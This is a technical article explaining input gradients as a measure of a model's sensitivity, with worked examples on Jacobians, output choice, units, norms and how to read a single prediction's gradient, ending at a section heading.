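# Input Gradients as a Measure of Model Sensitivity: What They Reveal and What They Miss

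## What an input gradient measures

The input gradient of a machine-learning model is the list of derivatives of one output with respect to each input feature, evaluated at a particular input. It measures how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. For an image classifier, the features are pixel values and the output might be the score for "car". For a model that predicts toxicity, the features might be counts of chemical groups in a molecule. Researchers were differentiating neural networks this way by 1990, well before deep networks made the technique popular. Much of the later literature concerns when these gradients are misleading.

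### Derivative, gradient and Jacobian

A trained model with fixed weights is a function that maps a vector of features x = (x₁, x₂, …) to one or more numbers. For example, a model with two features and one output might compute f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₂. At the input (2, 1), the output is 7. If x₁ increases by a tiny amount while x₂ stays fixed, the output increases by about four times that amount, because the derivative of x₁² is 2x₁, which equals 4 here. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 3 everywhere. The input gradient at (2, 1) is the vector of these two derivatives, (4, 3). At (5, 1) it would be (10, 3), so the gradient depends on the input as well as the model. The gradient points in the direction in which the output increases fastest, and its length, √(4² + 3²) = 5 at (2, 1), is called the gradient norm.

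Classifiers usually have one output per class. Suppose the model has a second output, g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, whose gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 2). Stacking the gradients, one row per output, gives the Jacobian:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f | 4 | 3 |
| g | 1 | 2 |

A column holds the response of every output to one feature. The derivative of g with respect to x₁ is x₂, so the entry for one feature can depend entirely on the value of another.

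The gradient earns its place through the first-order approximation. If d is a small change to the input, then

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add". For d = (0.1, 0.1) the formula predicts 7 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 7.7, and the true value is 7.71. For d = (1, 1) it predicts 14, and the true value is 15. A step ten times as long made the error a hundred times as large. For a smooth function the error is roughly half the curvature (the second derivative along the direction of the step) times the squared length of the step. Many neural networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise, and a network of this kind is piecewise linear. Inside one piece the approximation is exact, and the error comes from crossing into a neighbouring piece with other slopes. In both cases the gradient by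 itself contains no information about how far it can be trusted.

An input gradient takes little computation. Training software already uses backpropagation to find derivatives with respect to the weights, and continuing the same procedure back to the input layer gives the whole input gradient. A forward pass computes and stores the value of every unit. The backward pass then works from the output to the input, multiplying at each step by a weight or by the slope of an activation function. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the derivative for one feature as the sum, over all paths from that feature to the output, of the products along each path. Consider a network with hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and output 3h₁ + 2h₂. At (1, 2) the sums inside the units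 are 5 and −1, so h₁ = 5, h₂ = 0 and the output is 15. The output changes by 3 per unit of h₁ and by 2 per unit of h₂, but the slope of ReLU at −1 is zero, so paths through h₂ add nothing. The derivatives are therefore 3 × 1 = 3 for x₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for x₂. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, one backward pass gives the derivatives for all 150,528 features, whereas nudging the features one at a time would need an extra forward pass for each. A full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output.

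### From coefficients to gradients

In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, the gradient is (w₁, w₂) at every input, and the first-order approximation is exact for steps of any size. People who work with linear models routinely read the coefficients as a measure of how much each feature matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, call the gradient the "natural analog" of those coefficients for a deep network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, use the first-order approximation to treat the gradient the same way. Near a given image, they replace the network with the linear model whose weights are the gradient, then rank the pixels by the size of their weights.

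The analogy between an input gradient and a linear model's coefficients is limited, because a coefficient describes the linear model everywhere, while a gradient describes a network only in a neighbourhood of unknown size around the input. Even in a linear model, a feature's contribution to the output depends on its value as well as its coefficient.

### Sensitivity and attribution

Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra euro in x₂ adds far more to the predicted capital than one in x₁. But if the person invests 20,000 euros in x₁ and 500 in x₂, x₁ accounts for 21,000 euros of the predicted capital and x₂ for 5,000. Both rankings are correct. The gradient is useful for deciding where to invest the next euro, but explaining where the capital came from requires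 multiplying each gradient component by its input.

An input gradient measures sensitivity, which is how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Attribution, which divides a prediction among the features, also needs a reference point, and a gradient has none. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain that the features' shares should usually add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a baseline input such as a black image. Their example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the output is 1. The gradient there is (1, 1) whatever the baseline, and its entries add up to 2. Integrated gradients is a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance each feature travels. It gives ½ to each feature if the baseline is (0, 0), but 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ if the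 baseline is (1, 0).

A common shortcut is to multiply each entry of the gradient by the value of its feature. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) show in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that these products sum exactly to the network's output for ReLU networks without bias terms, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. In the small network above, for example, 3 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 15, which is its output. Sarpong and Commey's claim that the products add up correctly only when the model is linear is therefore slightly too strict, but most networks in use have biases, so this exception rarely helps in practice.

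*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) argues that no map with one number per feature can both measure local sensitivity and fully account for the output. A linear model with D features has D + 1 parameters, but such a map has only D numbers. For example, adding a fixed bonus of 1,000 euros to the investment model changes neither coefficient, so a map that depends only on the local coefficients stays the same. Subtracting a baseline prediction removes the constant in a linear model. In a piecewise-linear network, though, the baseline usually lies in a different piece with different slopes, so the attribution depends on more than the gradient at the input.

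The confusion is easier to make with images because both kinds of answer are shown as heatmaps. Montavon and colleagues square each entry of the gradient and point out that the squares sum to the squared gradient norm (16 + 9 = 25 in the first example above), so a sensitivity map divides up the local variation of the score. For a car detector, the map shows which pixels would make the image more or less of a car if they changed, but not what makes it a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a photograph that the classifier correctly labels "rooster" although yellow flowers hide part of the bird. A sensitivity map can mark the flowers, even though they aren't evidence of a rooster, because repainting those pixels to reveal more of the bird would probably raise the score.

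The same caution applies to features with low sensitivity. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a way to split a medical image into the part to which the prediction is locally most sensitive and a remainder, and warns against treating the remainder as "globally irrelevant".

Terminology varies between papers, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Simonyan and colleagues call a picture of the absolute gradient a saliency map. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which deals with language models, reserves "saliency" for gradient times input and integrated gradients, and uses "sensitivity" for the plain gradient. Ancona and colleagues call the plain gradient a local attribution method and the other two global attribution methods.

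### How the measure came into use

Early work on neural networks used sensitivity to remove inputs. In *Optimal Input Selection of Neural Networks by Sensitivity Analysis*, Takenaga, Abe and colleagues (1990) wanted to shrink a Hitachi network that recognised digits from 12 features. They derived the derivative of each output with respect to each input, but tested each feature across its range rather than relying on the derivative at a single point. For each digit, they held the other features at their averages, varied one feature, and checked whether the second-highest output ever overtook the highest. They considered a feature redundant if this never happened for almost every digit. They removed four of the 12 features without lowering the recognition rate.

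In *Sensitivity analysis for feedforward artificial neural networks with differentiable activation functions*, Hashem (1992) derived first- and second-order sensitivities and compared them with the true derivatives of the function the network was modelling. In *Sensitivity analysis for input vector in multilayer feedforward neural networks*, Fu and Chen (1993) obtained the full Jacobian and connected it with generalisation, which is how well a network performs on data outside its training set. Engelbrecht later wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer neural networks* (1999).

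This line of work continues in statistical software. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) presents an R package that computes the derivatives at every row of a dataset and reports their mean, standard deviation and root mean square for each input. The mean alone can be misleading, because a feature whose derivative is +1 for half the data and −1 for the other half has a mean derivative of zero.

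Partly because of this kind of cancellation, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained individual predictions instead of whole datasets in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability at that input. A positive entry means that raising the feature slightly would raise the probability, and the size of the entry gives the strength of the effect. Their main test used 6,512 chemical compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. A Gaussian process classifier (a smooth probabilistic model) predicted whether each compound causes mutations. On the 4,512 compounds held out for testing, nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations showed positive gradients, and all five known to counteract them showed negative ones.

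The result for steroids is more telling. Epoxide groups generally make a molecule mutagenic, but chemists had known since the 1980s that they don't have this effect in steroids. The gradient for the epoxide feature was slightly below zero for nearly all steroids containing an epoxide and positive for other compounds. An average over the dataset would have hidden this exception. The result is good evidence that local gradients can recover real structure, but it comes from a smooth model with 142 meaningful inputs, a much easier setting than a deep network with about 150,000 pixel values as inputs.

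Baehrens and colleagues also computed gradients for images of handwritten digits. For a "2", the large entries often fell where a stroke was missing, on blank pixels that would have to darken for the classifier to label the image an "8". These gradients are easy to understand as instructions for editing the image.

Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to deep image networks, using a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Their saliency map gives each pixel the largest absolute derivative of the class score across its three colour channels. They expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to initialise a segmentation program that drew boxes around objects. The boxes had a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, against 29.9% for the winner. This was a respectable result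 for a network trained only on image labels, since the winning method was fully supervised. It shows that large gradients tend to fall near the object, but localisation scores cannot show whether the network's decision depended on those pixels.

Input gradients have three uses. They help explain a prediction, because their entries indicate which small changes to the input would move the output most. They help compare models, because the gradient norm or Jacobian norm gives a single number for how strongly each model reacts to small changes. They can also be used to regularise training, because a penalty on the size of the gradient pushes the model towards a smoother function. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested this option in *SmoothGrad* as a way to get cleaner sensitivity maps.

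The two faults of input gradients that have drawn the most attention are saturation and noise. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the output of an image network often levels off well before the input reaches its actual values, so an important feature can have a tiny gradient. Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated the noise by moving between two images that look the same to a person and recording large swings in the derivatives at a single pixel.

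## Choosing the output, the input units and the norm

The size of an input gradient depends on whether we differentiate a logit or a probability, how we scale the pixels, and which norm we use to reduce the gradient to a single number. Two correct calculations for the same classifier and image can therefore differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

### Logit, probability or log-loss

A classifier has at least three outputs worth differentiating with respect to the input. The logit z_c is the raw score for class c. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k). Training usually minimises the log-loss, −log p_c, where c is the correct class.

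With two classes, the probability p of the first depends only on the margin m = z₁ − z₂, through the sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its derivative is

dp/dm = e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)² = p(1 − p),

so by the chain rule ∇p = p(1 − p)∇m. The derivative of −log p with respect to the margin is −(1 − p), so the log-loss gradient is −(1 − p)∇m. Suppose the second logit is constant and the first rises by 2 per unit of some feature. The derivatives for that feature are then:

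| Margin | Probability | Derivative of the logit | Derivative of the probability | Derivative of the log-loss (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 2 | 0.0133 | 0.0134 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 2 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 2 | 0.00009 | 2.0 |

The last row shows that the log-loss gradient stays large when the model is confidently wrong, which is why log-loss works well for training. But the gradient vanishes for confident, correct predictions, which are often the ones people want explained.

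The probability's tiny derivative at a margin of 10 correctly indicates that small changes to the feature have little effect. Lowering the feature by one unit reduces the margin to 8, and the probability barely moves, to 0.9997. But lowering it by five units brings the margin to 0 and the probability to 0.5, while the first-order approximation for the probability predicts a fall of only 0.0005. The logit's derivative predicts the logit's fall of 10 exactly, because this logit is linear in the feature. Rounding makes the probability's gradient even less informative, because in 32-bit arithmetic a sigmoid output at a margin of 18 rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient is exactly zero.

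For this reason, *GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit of the predicted class instead of its log-loss. The system classifies examples with missing parts, such as a photograph of a car with an incomplete table of data, and uses gradients to decide how far to rely on each piece of the filled-in input. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the factor 1 − p can hurt accuracy in a related task, tracing a language model's answer to the training documents behind it. They taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents were responsible. In one test, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents with log-loss and 35% with the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient lacks the factor. With the log-odds and only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document, the method found all of them.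 These gradients were taken with respect to the model's weights, but the factor arises at the output, before the backward pass reaches weights or inputs. It therefore shrinks input gradients in the same way, though the gain from removing it may be different.

With more than two classes, the log-odds of class c equal z_c − log Σ exp(z_k), where the sum runs over the other classes. Their gradient is

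∇z_c − Σ q_k∇z_k, with q_k = p_k/(1 − p_c),

which is the gradient of the class's own logit minus a weighted average of its rivals' gradients. The gradient of p_c is p_c(1 − p_c) times this vector, and the gradient of the log-loss is −(1 − p_c) times it. All three therefore lie along the same line. If a program rescales each saliency map to its own largest absolute value, the maps for probability, log-loss and log-odds at a given input are identical. The choice among them matters for comparing one input with another, and for methods such as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients that add up gradients from several inputs, because the factor varies from input to input.

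*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding formula for Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight regions in a convolutional network's feature maps. The algebra also explains why maps computed from log-probabilities rarely differed noticeably from those computed from probabilities in preliminary tests reported in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023).

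The probability gradient shrinks when a model is highly confident in one class, but not necessarily when probability is concentrated on a few classes. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) derives an exact many-class version of p(1 − p). If every logit may change by at most a small amount δ, the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most 4δ × P(1 − P), where P is the total probability of a group of classes, chosen to be as close to one half as possible. If a model splits its probability evenly between two of 1,000 classes, P = ½ and its probabilities are as sensitive to the logits as they can be. If it gives a single class a probability of 0.99995, the bound falls to about 0.0002δ. Emadi derived the bound for attention weights inside a language model, which come from the same softmax function as class probabilities.

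### Adding the same function to every logit

These results seem to favour the logit, but a single logit's gradient can change when the model's probabilities don't. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function s(x) to every logit therefore changes every logit gradient by ∇s(x) but leaves the probabilities, the loss and their gradients the same.

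Suppose a classifier has logits z₁ = 3x and z₂ = x, so the derivative of the first is 3. Adding s(x) = −3x to both gives z₁ = 0 and z₂ = −2x. This is the same classifier, but the derivative of the first logit is now zero. A different s could make that derivative any number. With images, the right choice of s could make the gradient of a logit resemble any picture that is the gradient of some function.

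*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters VGG19, a standard image network, without changing its final outputs. Grad-CAM maps computed from the altered network's logits no longer locate the football in a test photograph, but maps computed from its probabilities are unchanged. An auditor therefore cannot rely on the gradient of a single logit when the network comes from someone with a reason to mislead.

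Few networks contain a deliberate shift of this kind, but log-loss does not constrain the shared part of the logits in ordinary training either. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that, after ordinary training, this part reflects what typical inputs look like. If exp(z_c) is read as an unnormalised density over images and classes, then ∇z_c is the gradient of log p(x | c), the direction in which an image becomes more typical of class c. They found that training networks to match this density more closely to the real images made the gradient maps clearer, and that worsening the match made them less clear. Their suggestion would explain why logit gradients usually look sensible, but it would also mean that the gradients partly describe what a cat photograph looks like rather than what makes the model choose "cat" over "dog".

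Differentiating a difference of logits, such as z_cat − z_dog, solves both problems, because the shared function cancels and no factor shrinks with confidence. In the example above, the derivative of z₁ − z₂ is 2 before and after the shift. However, someone has to choose the rival class, and the gradient shows only how the input affects the score for cat relative to dog. The log-odds avoid this choice by weighting the rivals by their probabilities. Neither output helps when units inside the network have saturated.

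Experiments haven't settled which output gives the best maps. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* favours probabilities, because a map of a single logit can also highlight regions that belong to other classes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests methods on models with a planted trigger, so the researchers know which pixels matter. Plain gradients and integrated gradients localised better with logits, whereas Grad-CAM-family methods did better with probabilities. Plain gradients' scores also differed considerably between the two outputs, so a gradient map is hard to interpret or reproduce if the output isn't stated.

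The output to differentiate can usually be chosen by purpose. The gradient of the probability is suitable for finding out how far a displayed probability will move. A logit difference or the log-odds is safer for explaining a decision between classes.

### Units of the input

A derivative is measured in units of output per unit of the feature. Suppose a model's output rises by 50 per metre of a person's height and by 2 per year of age, so height appears to matter more. If the dataset records height in centimetres instead, the derivative for height becomes 0.5 and age appears to matter more, though the model makes the same predictions. In general, multiplying a feature by a constant a divides its derivative by a.

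The same issue arises in image preprocessing. Scaling pixels from 0–255 down to 0–1 makes every derivative 255 times larger. Many pipelines then subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.225, the derivatives with respect to the final values are 0.225 × 255 ≈ 57 times those with respect to the original pixels. Comparing the gradient norms of two networks with different preprocessing is meaningless unless both gradients are taken with respect to the same input. The simplest remedy is to treat the preprocessing as part of the model and differentiate with respect to the original pixels.

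The usual remedy for features of different kinds is to standardise them, replacing x with (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the feature's mean and σ its standard deviation. The derivative with respect to the standardised feature is σ times the original derivative, so multiplying each component of an existing gradient by that feature's σ has the same effect as retraining an equivalent model on standardised data. If height has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and age one of 15 years, the scaled derivatives are 5 and 30. Age now has the larger derivative, whether the dataset records height in metres or centimetres.

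Multiplying a derivative by the feature's standard deviation also changes what it measures. The scaled derivative estimates how much the output would change if the feature moved by one standard deviation, so it depends on the dataset as well as the model. For example, a yes-or-no feature that is present in 1% of cases has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so scaling shrinks its derivative about tenfold, even for someone who has the feature. Two identical models can also have different scaled gradients if their standard deviations come from different datasets.

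*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) avoided this last problem when comparing training runs of a critic, a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. It multiplied the critic's gradient for each feature channel by that channel's spread, calculated once on a reference set and used for every run.

Gradient times input also stays the same when a feature is rescaled, because the derivative shrinks by the same factor as the feature grows. But it depends on where the scale's zero is. If an output rises by 3 per degree, the product at 20 °C is 3 × 20 = 60, while the same temperature in kelvins gives 3 × 293 = 879.

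The gradient norm also depends on the scale of the output. Doubling every logit doubles every logit gradient without changing the predicted class, so one model may have a larger logit-gradient norm than another only because its logits are larger.

### Norms of a gradient

Three norms are in common use. For the gradient (3, 4), they are:

| Norm | Calculation | Value | Limit on the perturbation | Worst perturbation for a limit of 0.1 | Change in output |
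|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 + 4 | 7 | Each feature changes by at most 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 |
| L2 | √(9 + 16) | 5 | The Euclidean length is at most 0.1 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | max(3, 4) | 4 | The absolute changes add up to at most 0.1 | (0, 0.1) | 0.4 |

To first order, each gradient norm equals the largest change in the output per unit of the corresponding kind of perturbation. The pairing is easy to get backwards. The L1 norm of the gradient applies when the perturbation has an L-infinity limit, which caps the change in each feature separately.

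The choice of norm can reverse a comparison. A second model with gradient (0, 5.5) is less sensitive than the first by the L1 norm (5.5 against 7) but more sensitive by the L2 norm (5.5 against 5). The first model is more exposed to an attacker who can change every feature slightly, while the second is more exposed to an attacker who can make only changes of limited Euclidean length.

With many features, the norms differ enormously. If all 150,528 entries of the gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image are 0.001, the L-infinity norm is 0.001, the L2 norm is 0.39 and the L1 norm is about 151. An imperceptible change to every pixel, of 1/255 of its range, can then move the output by 151/255 ≈ 0.6, although no single pixel has much effect.

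### Average and worst-case sensitivity

For several outputs, the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian measures the response to random noise. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, give the derivation. Let Δx be Gaussian noise whose entries are independent, with mean zero and a small variance ε. To first order, the output changes by JΔx, and the expected squared length of this change is

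E‖JΔx‖² = Σᵢ E(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ Δxⱼ)² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ² ε = ε‖J‖²_F.

The second step works because E[Δxⱼ Δxₖ] is zero for two different features, so only the squared terms remain. The Jacobian from the first section, with rows (4, 3) and (1, 2), has a squared Frobenius norm of 16 + 9 + 1 + 4 = 30. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each feature therefore moves the outputs by about 0.01 × √30 ≈ 0.055. Novak and colleagues used the Jacobian norm of the class probabilities because they found that the logit version predicted test performance less well.

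The spectral norm is the worst-case sensitivity, the largest value of ‖Jd‖ over all perturbations d of length 1. For this Jacobian it is 5.40, close to the Frobenius norm of 5.48, because nearly all the sensitivity lies along one direction. In the perpendicular direction, the outputs move by only 0.93 per unit of perturbation. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* that a large Frobenius norm does not guarantee that a robot's prediction model responds in every direction.

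Two Jacobians can also have the same Frobenius norm but different worst cases. A Jacobian with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) and one with rows (√50, 0) and (0, 0) both have a Frobenius norm of 7.07. Their spectral norms are 5 and 7.07. Noise affects both models equally on average, but an attacker can change the second model's output about 40% more.

For a single output, the Jacobian has one row, and both norms equal the L2 norm of the gradient g. Even so, random and worst-case perturbations have very different effects. The worst perturbation of length r points along g and changes the output by r‖g‖. For a random perturbation of the same length, on average only 1/D of the squared length lies along g, where D is the number of features, so its typical (root-mean-square) effect is r‖g‖/√D. For the 224 by 224 colour image, √150,528 ≈ 388, so a random perturbation typically changes the output about 1/388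 as much as the worst one of the same length.

Suppose the gradient norm is 2 and each pixel value receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise vector has a length of about 0.01 × 388 = 3.88 and typically changes the output by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. A perturbation of the same length along the gradient would change the output by about 7.8, if the first-order approximation held that far. Testing a model with random noise therefore gives only weak evidence of how it would respond to a deliberate attack.

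Real disturbances rarely affect all features equally or independently. Yu and colleagues note that the expected squared response is then the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of JCJᵀ, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J and C is the covariance matrix of the disturbance. If the features vary independently but with different spreads, this means multiplying each column of the Jacobian by its feature's spread before taking the Frobenius norm. The discussion of units uses the same scaling.

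For text, the norm can either combine the changes over all tokens or take only the change in the most affected token. Emadi shows that a standard bound on attention in the Frobenius norm, which combines the changes over all tokens, contains a factor of √L for a sequence of L tokens. For 1,024 tokens, this factor is 32. Attention forms weighted averages of tokens, and this averaging step cannot amplify a change measured by the most affected token. Whether sensitivity appears to grow with the length of a text can therefore depend on the norm alone.

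### How sums cancel

Suppose a model with two outputs has a Jacobian with rows (3, −1) and (−3, 1). Each output responds strongly to the input, but the rows sum to (0, 0), so the gradient of the summed output is zero. The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is √20 ≈ 4.5.

Summing the outputs is an easy mistake to make, since gradient routines expect a single number and the sum quickly provides one. With class probabilities, the result is useless for any model. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, apart from rounding error.

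Li and colleagues found the same problem in a common training penalty for critics with many outputs, which averages the outputs before differentiating. With n outputs, the average captures only one of the n directions in the output space. The researchers show that the mean squared gradient norm of the outputs equals the squared norm of their mean gradient plus the spread of the gradients around that mean. If two outputs have gradients (3, −1) and (−3, 1), this is 10 = 0 + 10, so averaging loses everything. If the gradients are (4, 3) and (1, 2), it is 15 = 12.5 + 2.5, so averaging loses only the spread of 2.5. The amount lost depends on how much the gradients differ, which can't be determined from their average.

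Cancellation also occurs within one gradient. A language model represents each token by hundreds of numbers, so a score for the whole token has to combine their derivatives. Shi and colleagues multiply each derivative by the difference between the current value and a reference value of zero, then add up the absolute products. If two products are 2 and −1.9, the signed sum is 0.1 and the absolute sum is 3.9. The signed sum is the better estimate of the effect of replacing the token with the reference. The absolute sum shows that the model responds strongly to parts of the token, but it can exaggerate the token's overall effect.

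If the examples in a batch don't influence one another's outputs, summing one chosen output over the batch and running a single backward pass gives each example's own gradient. Averaging instead of summing divides each gradient by the batch size, so the gradient norms from a batch of 32 are 32 times too small.

### Products with the Jacobian

A full Jacobian is often impractical to compute. For 1,000 classes and 150,528 pixel values, it has about 150 million entries and takes 1,000 backward passes. For most questions, a product of the Jacobian with a vector is enough.

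A vector-Jacobian product, vᵀJ, is the gradient of the weighted sum of outputs v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + …, and it takes one backward pass to compute. If J has rows (4, 3) and (1, 2), the weights (1, 0) give the first row, and the weights (1, −1) give (3, 1), the gradient of f₁ − f₂. The gradient of a logit difference therefore takes no more computation than the gradient of a single logit.

A Jacobian-vector product, Ju, gives the response of all outputs to one input direction u. For u = (0.1, 0.1), the product is (0.7, 0.3). Forward-mode differentiation can compute it in one forward pass by carrying derivatives along with the values. Two ordinary passes can approximate it as (f(x + hu) − f(x))/h with a small h. Jacobian-vector products suit models with few inputs and many outputs, while vector-Jacobian products suit models with many inputs and few outputs.

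Random weights make it possible to estimate the Frobenius norm without computing every row. The method bears the name of Hutchinson, who published it in 1990. Choose each entry of v to be +1 or −1 with equal probability, compute vᵀJ and take its squared length. Writing g₁, g₂, … for the rows of the Jacobian,

‖vᵀJ‖² = Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖² + Σ vᵢvⱼ(gᵢ · gⱼ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of different rows. Each vᵢvⱼ is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the second sum averages zero and the expected value is ‖J‖²_F. For rows (4, 3) and (1, 2), the weights (1, 1) give (5, 5), with squared length 50, and the weights (1, −1) give (3, 1), with squared length 10. Reversing both signs changes nothing, so the average is 30, exactly the squared Frobenius norm.

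A single draw can be far off, as the values 50 and 10 show. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate has no error when the rows are at right angles to one another, and that it is worst when every row is the same vector or its negative. This is true of the cancelling rows (3, −1) and (−3, 1), for which a single draw gives either 0 or 40 when the true value is 20. The standard deviation of an average over P draws is at most √(2/P) times the true value. For 100 draws this limit is 14%, and for 1,000 classes, 100 draws take a tenth of the computation of an exact calculation. Gaussian weights also give the correct value on average, but with more noise. For rows (4, 3) and (1, 2), the standard deviation of one draw is 41, compared with 20 for random signs.

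The squared norms of the vectors vᵀJ have to be averaged before taking the square root. Averaging the vectors before squaring makes the expected result P times too small. Taking the square root of each draw before averaging also gives a value that is too low, (√50 + √10)/2 ≈ 5.1 in the example, where the true norm is 5.48. One draw per image was enough for Li and colleagues' training penalty, because the errors average out over many images and training steps. Finding the norm at a single input takes many draws, or one backward pass per output if there are only a few outputs.

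Computing the spectral norm takes both kinds of product. The procedure is to start with any input direction u, compute Ju, multiply the result by Jᵀ with a backward pass, rescale to length 1 and repeat. Each round turns u further towards the most sensitive direction, unless u started at exactly a right angle to it. For the Jacobian above, one round from (1, 1) gives a direction proportional to (31, 27). The outputs move by 5.40 per unit along this direction, which equals the spectral norm to two decimal places. Convergence is slower when the two most sensitive directions are almost equally strong.

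## Reading the gradient of one prediction

A gradient that is neither saturated nor noisy can be used only to estimate how much the output would change if one feature changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. People often also conclude that the feature is evidence present in the input, that removing it would change the decision, or that it has the same effect in the world. All of these conclusions can be false even when the gradient is exactly right.

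### What a correct gradient supports

Linear models show this most clearly because their first-order approximation is exact at any distance. Suppose a spam filter's score rises by 2 for each occurrence of the word "free". The derivative with respect to the word's count is 2 even for an email that doesn't contain it. Adding "free" would raise the score, but the word contributes nothing to the current score.

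Removing a feature with a large derivative can change a prediction less than removing one with a small derivative. Suppose a bank approves a loan if 0.5 × (number of accounts) + 0.1 × (income in thousands of euros) − 4 is above zero. An applicant with two accounts and an income of 60,000 euros scores 1 + 6 − 4 = 3. The derivative for accounts is five times the derivative for income. Yet with no accounts the applicant still scores 2 and gets the loan, while with no income the score falls to −3 and the bank refuses. To predict the effect of removing a feature, we need its value, whatever replaces it and the score's distance from the threshold, none of which the gradient contains.

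A weather model's predicted chance of rain may have a large negative derivative with respect to a barometer reading. Pushing the needle down by hand would raise the predicted chance of rain but not the actual one. In the chemistry experiment by Baehrens and colleagues, the gradients did match real toxic effects, but the evidence for this came from earlier chemical research and could not have come from the gradients alone.

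### A large gradient on an uninformative feature

A feature can be present and have a large derivative yet contain no information about what the model predicts. In an example that goes back to Haufe and colleagues in 2014, one feature is a signal plus noise and the other is the noise alone. These could be the readings of two microphones in a room with a fan, where the first picks up a voice and the fan's hum and the second picks up only the hum. If the voice has strength 5 and the hum 3, the readings are x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 3.

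The best predictor of the voice is x₁ − x₂, which equals 5 however loud the fan is. Its gradient is (1, −1), so the derivatives for the two microphones are equal in size. But if the voice and the hum vary independently, the second reading alone carries no information about the voice. If the second microphone recorded the hum at a tenth of its strength, the best predictor would be x₁ − 10x₂, and this uninformative reading would have a derivative ten times as large as the other.

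The gradient correctly predicts that raising x₂ alone by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1, but neither the voice nor the fan can raise only x₂. A louder fan raises both readings equally, and the dot product of the gradient (1, −1) with (1, 1) is zero, so the gradient predicts no change in the output. A louder voice raises only the first reading, so it moves the input in the direction (1, 0).

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, give a formula for this direction, which I will call the pattern of the signal. For a linear model with weights w and output y, it is

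a = cov[x, y] / (wᵀcov[x, y]),

where cov[x, y] lists the covariance of each feature with the output. In the example the output is the voice. If its variance is v, the covariances are (v, 0) and wᵀcov[x, y] = v, so the pattern is (1, 0). The weights describe how to extract the signal, and the pattern describes how the signal appears in the features. PatternNet, one of the methods that Kindermans and colleagues tested, estimates such patterns from data for the units of a network.

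A pattern cannot replace the gradient, because it leaves out inputs the model depends on. The second microphone's entry in the pattern is zero, but if that microphone failed and read zero, the output would jump from 5 to 8. Someone debugging the model therefore needs the gradient, even though only the pattern shows where the voice is audible. Background pixels in an image classifier might likewise have large derivatives because the network uses them to cancel a disturbance, such as uneven lighting, that also affects the object.

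### When features interact

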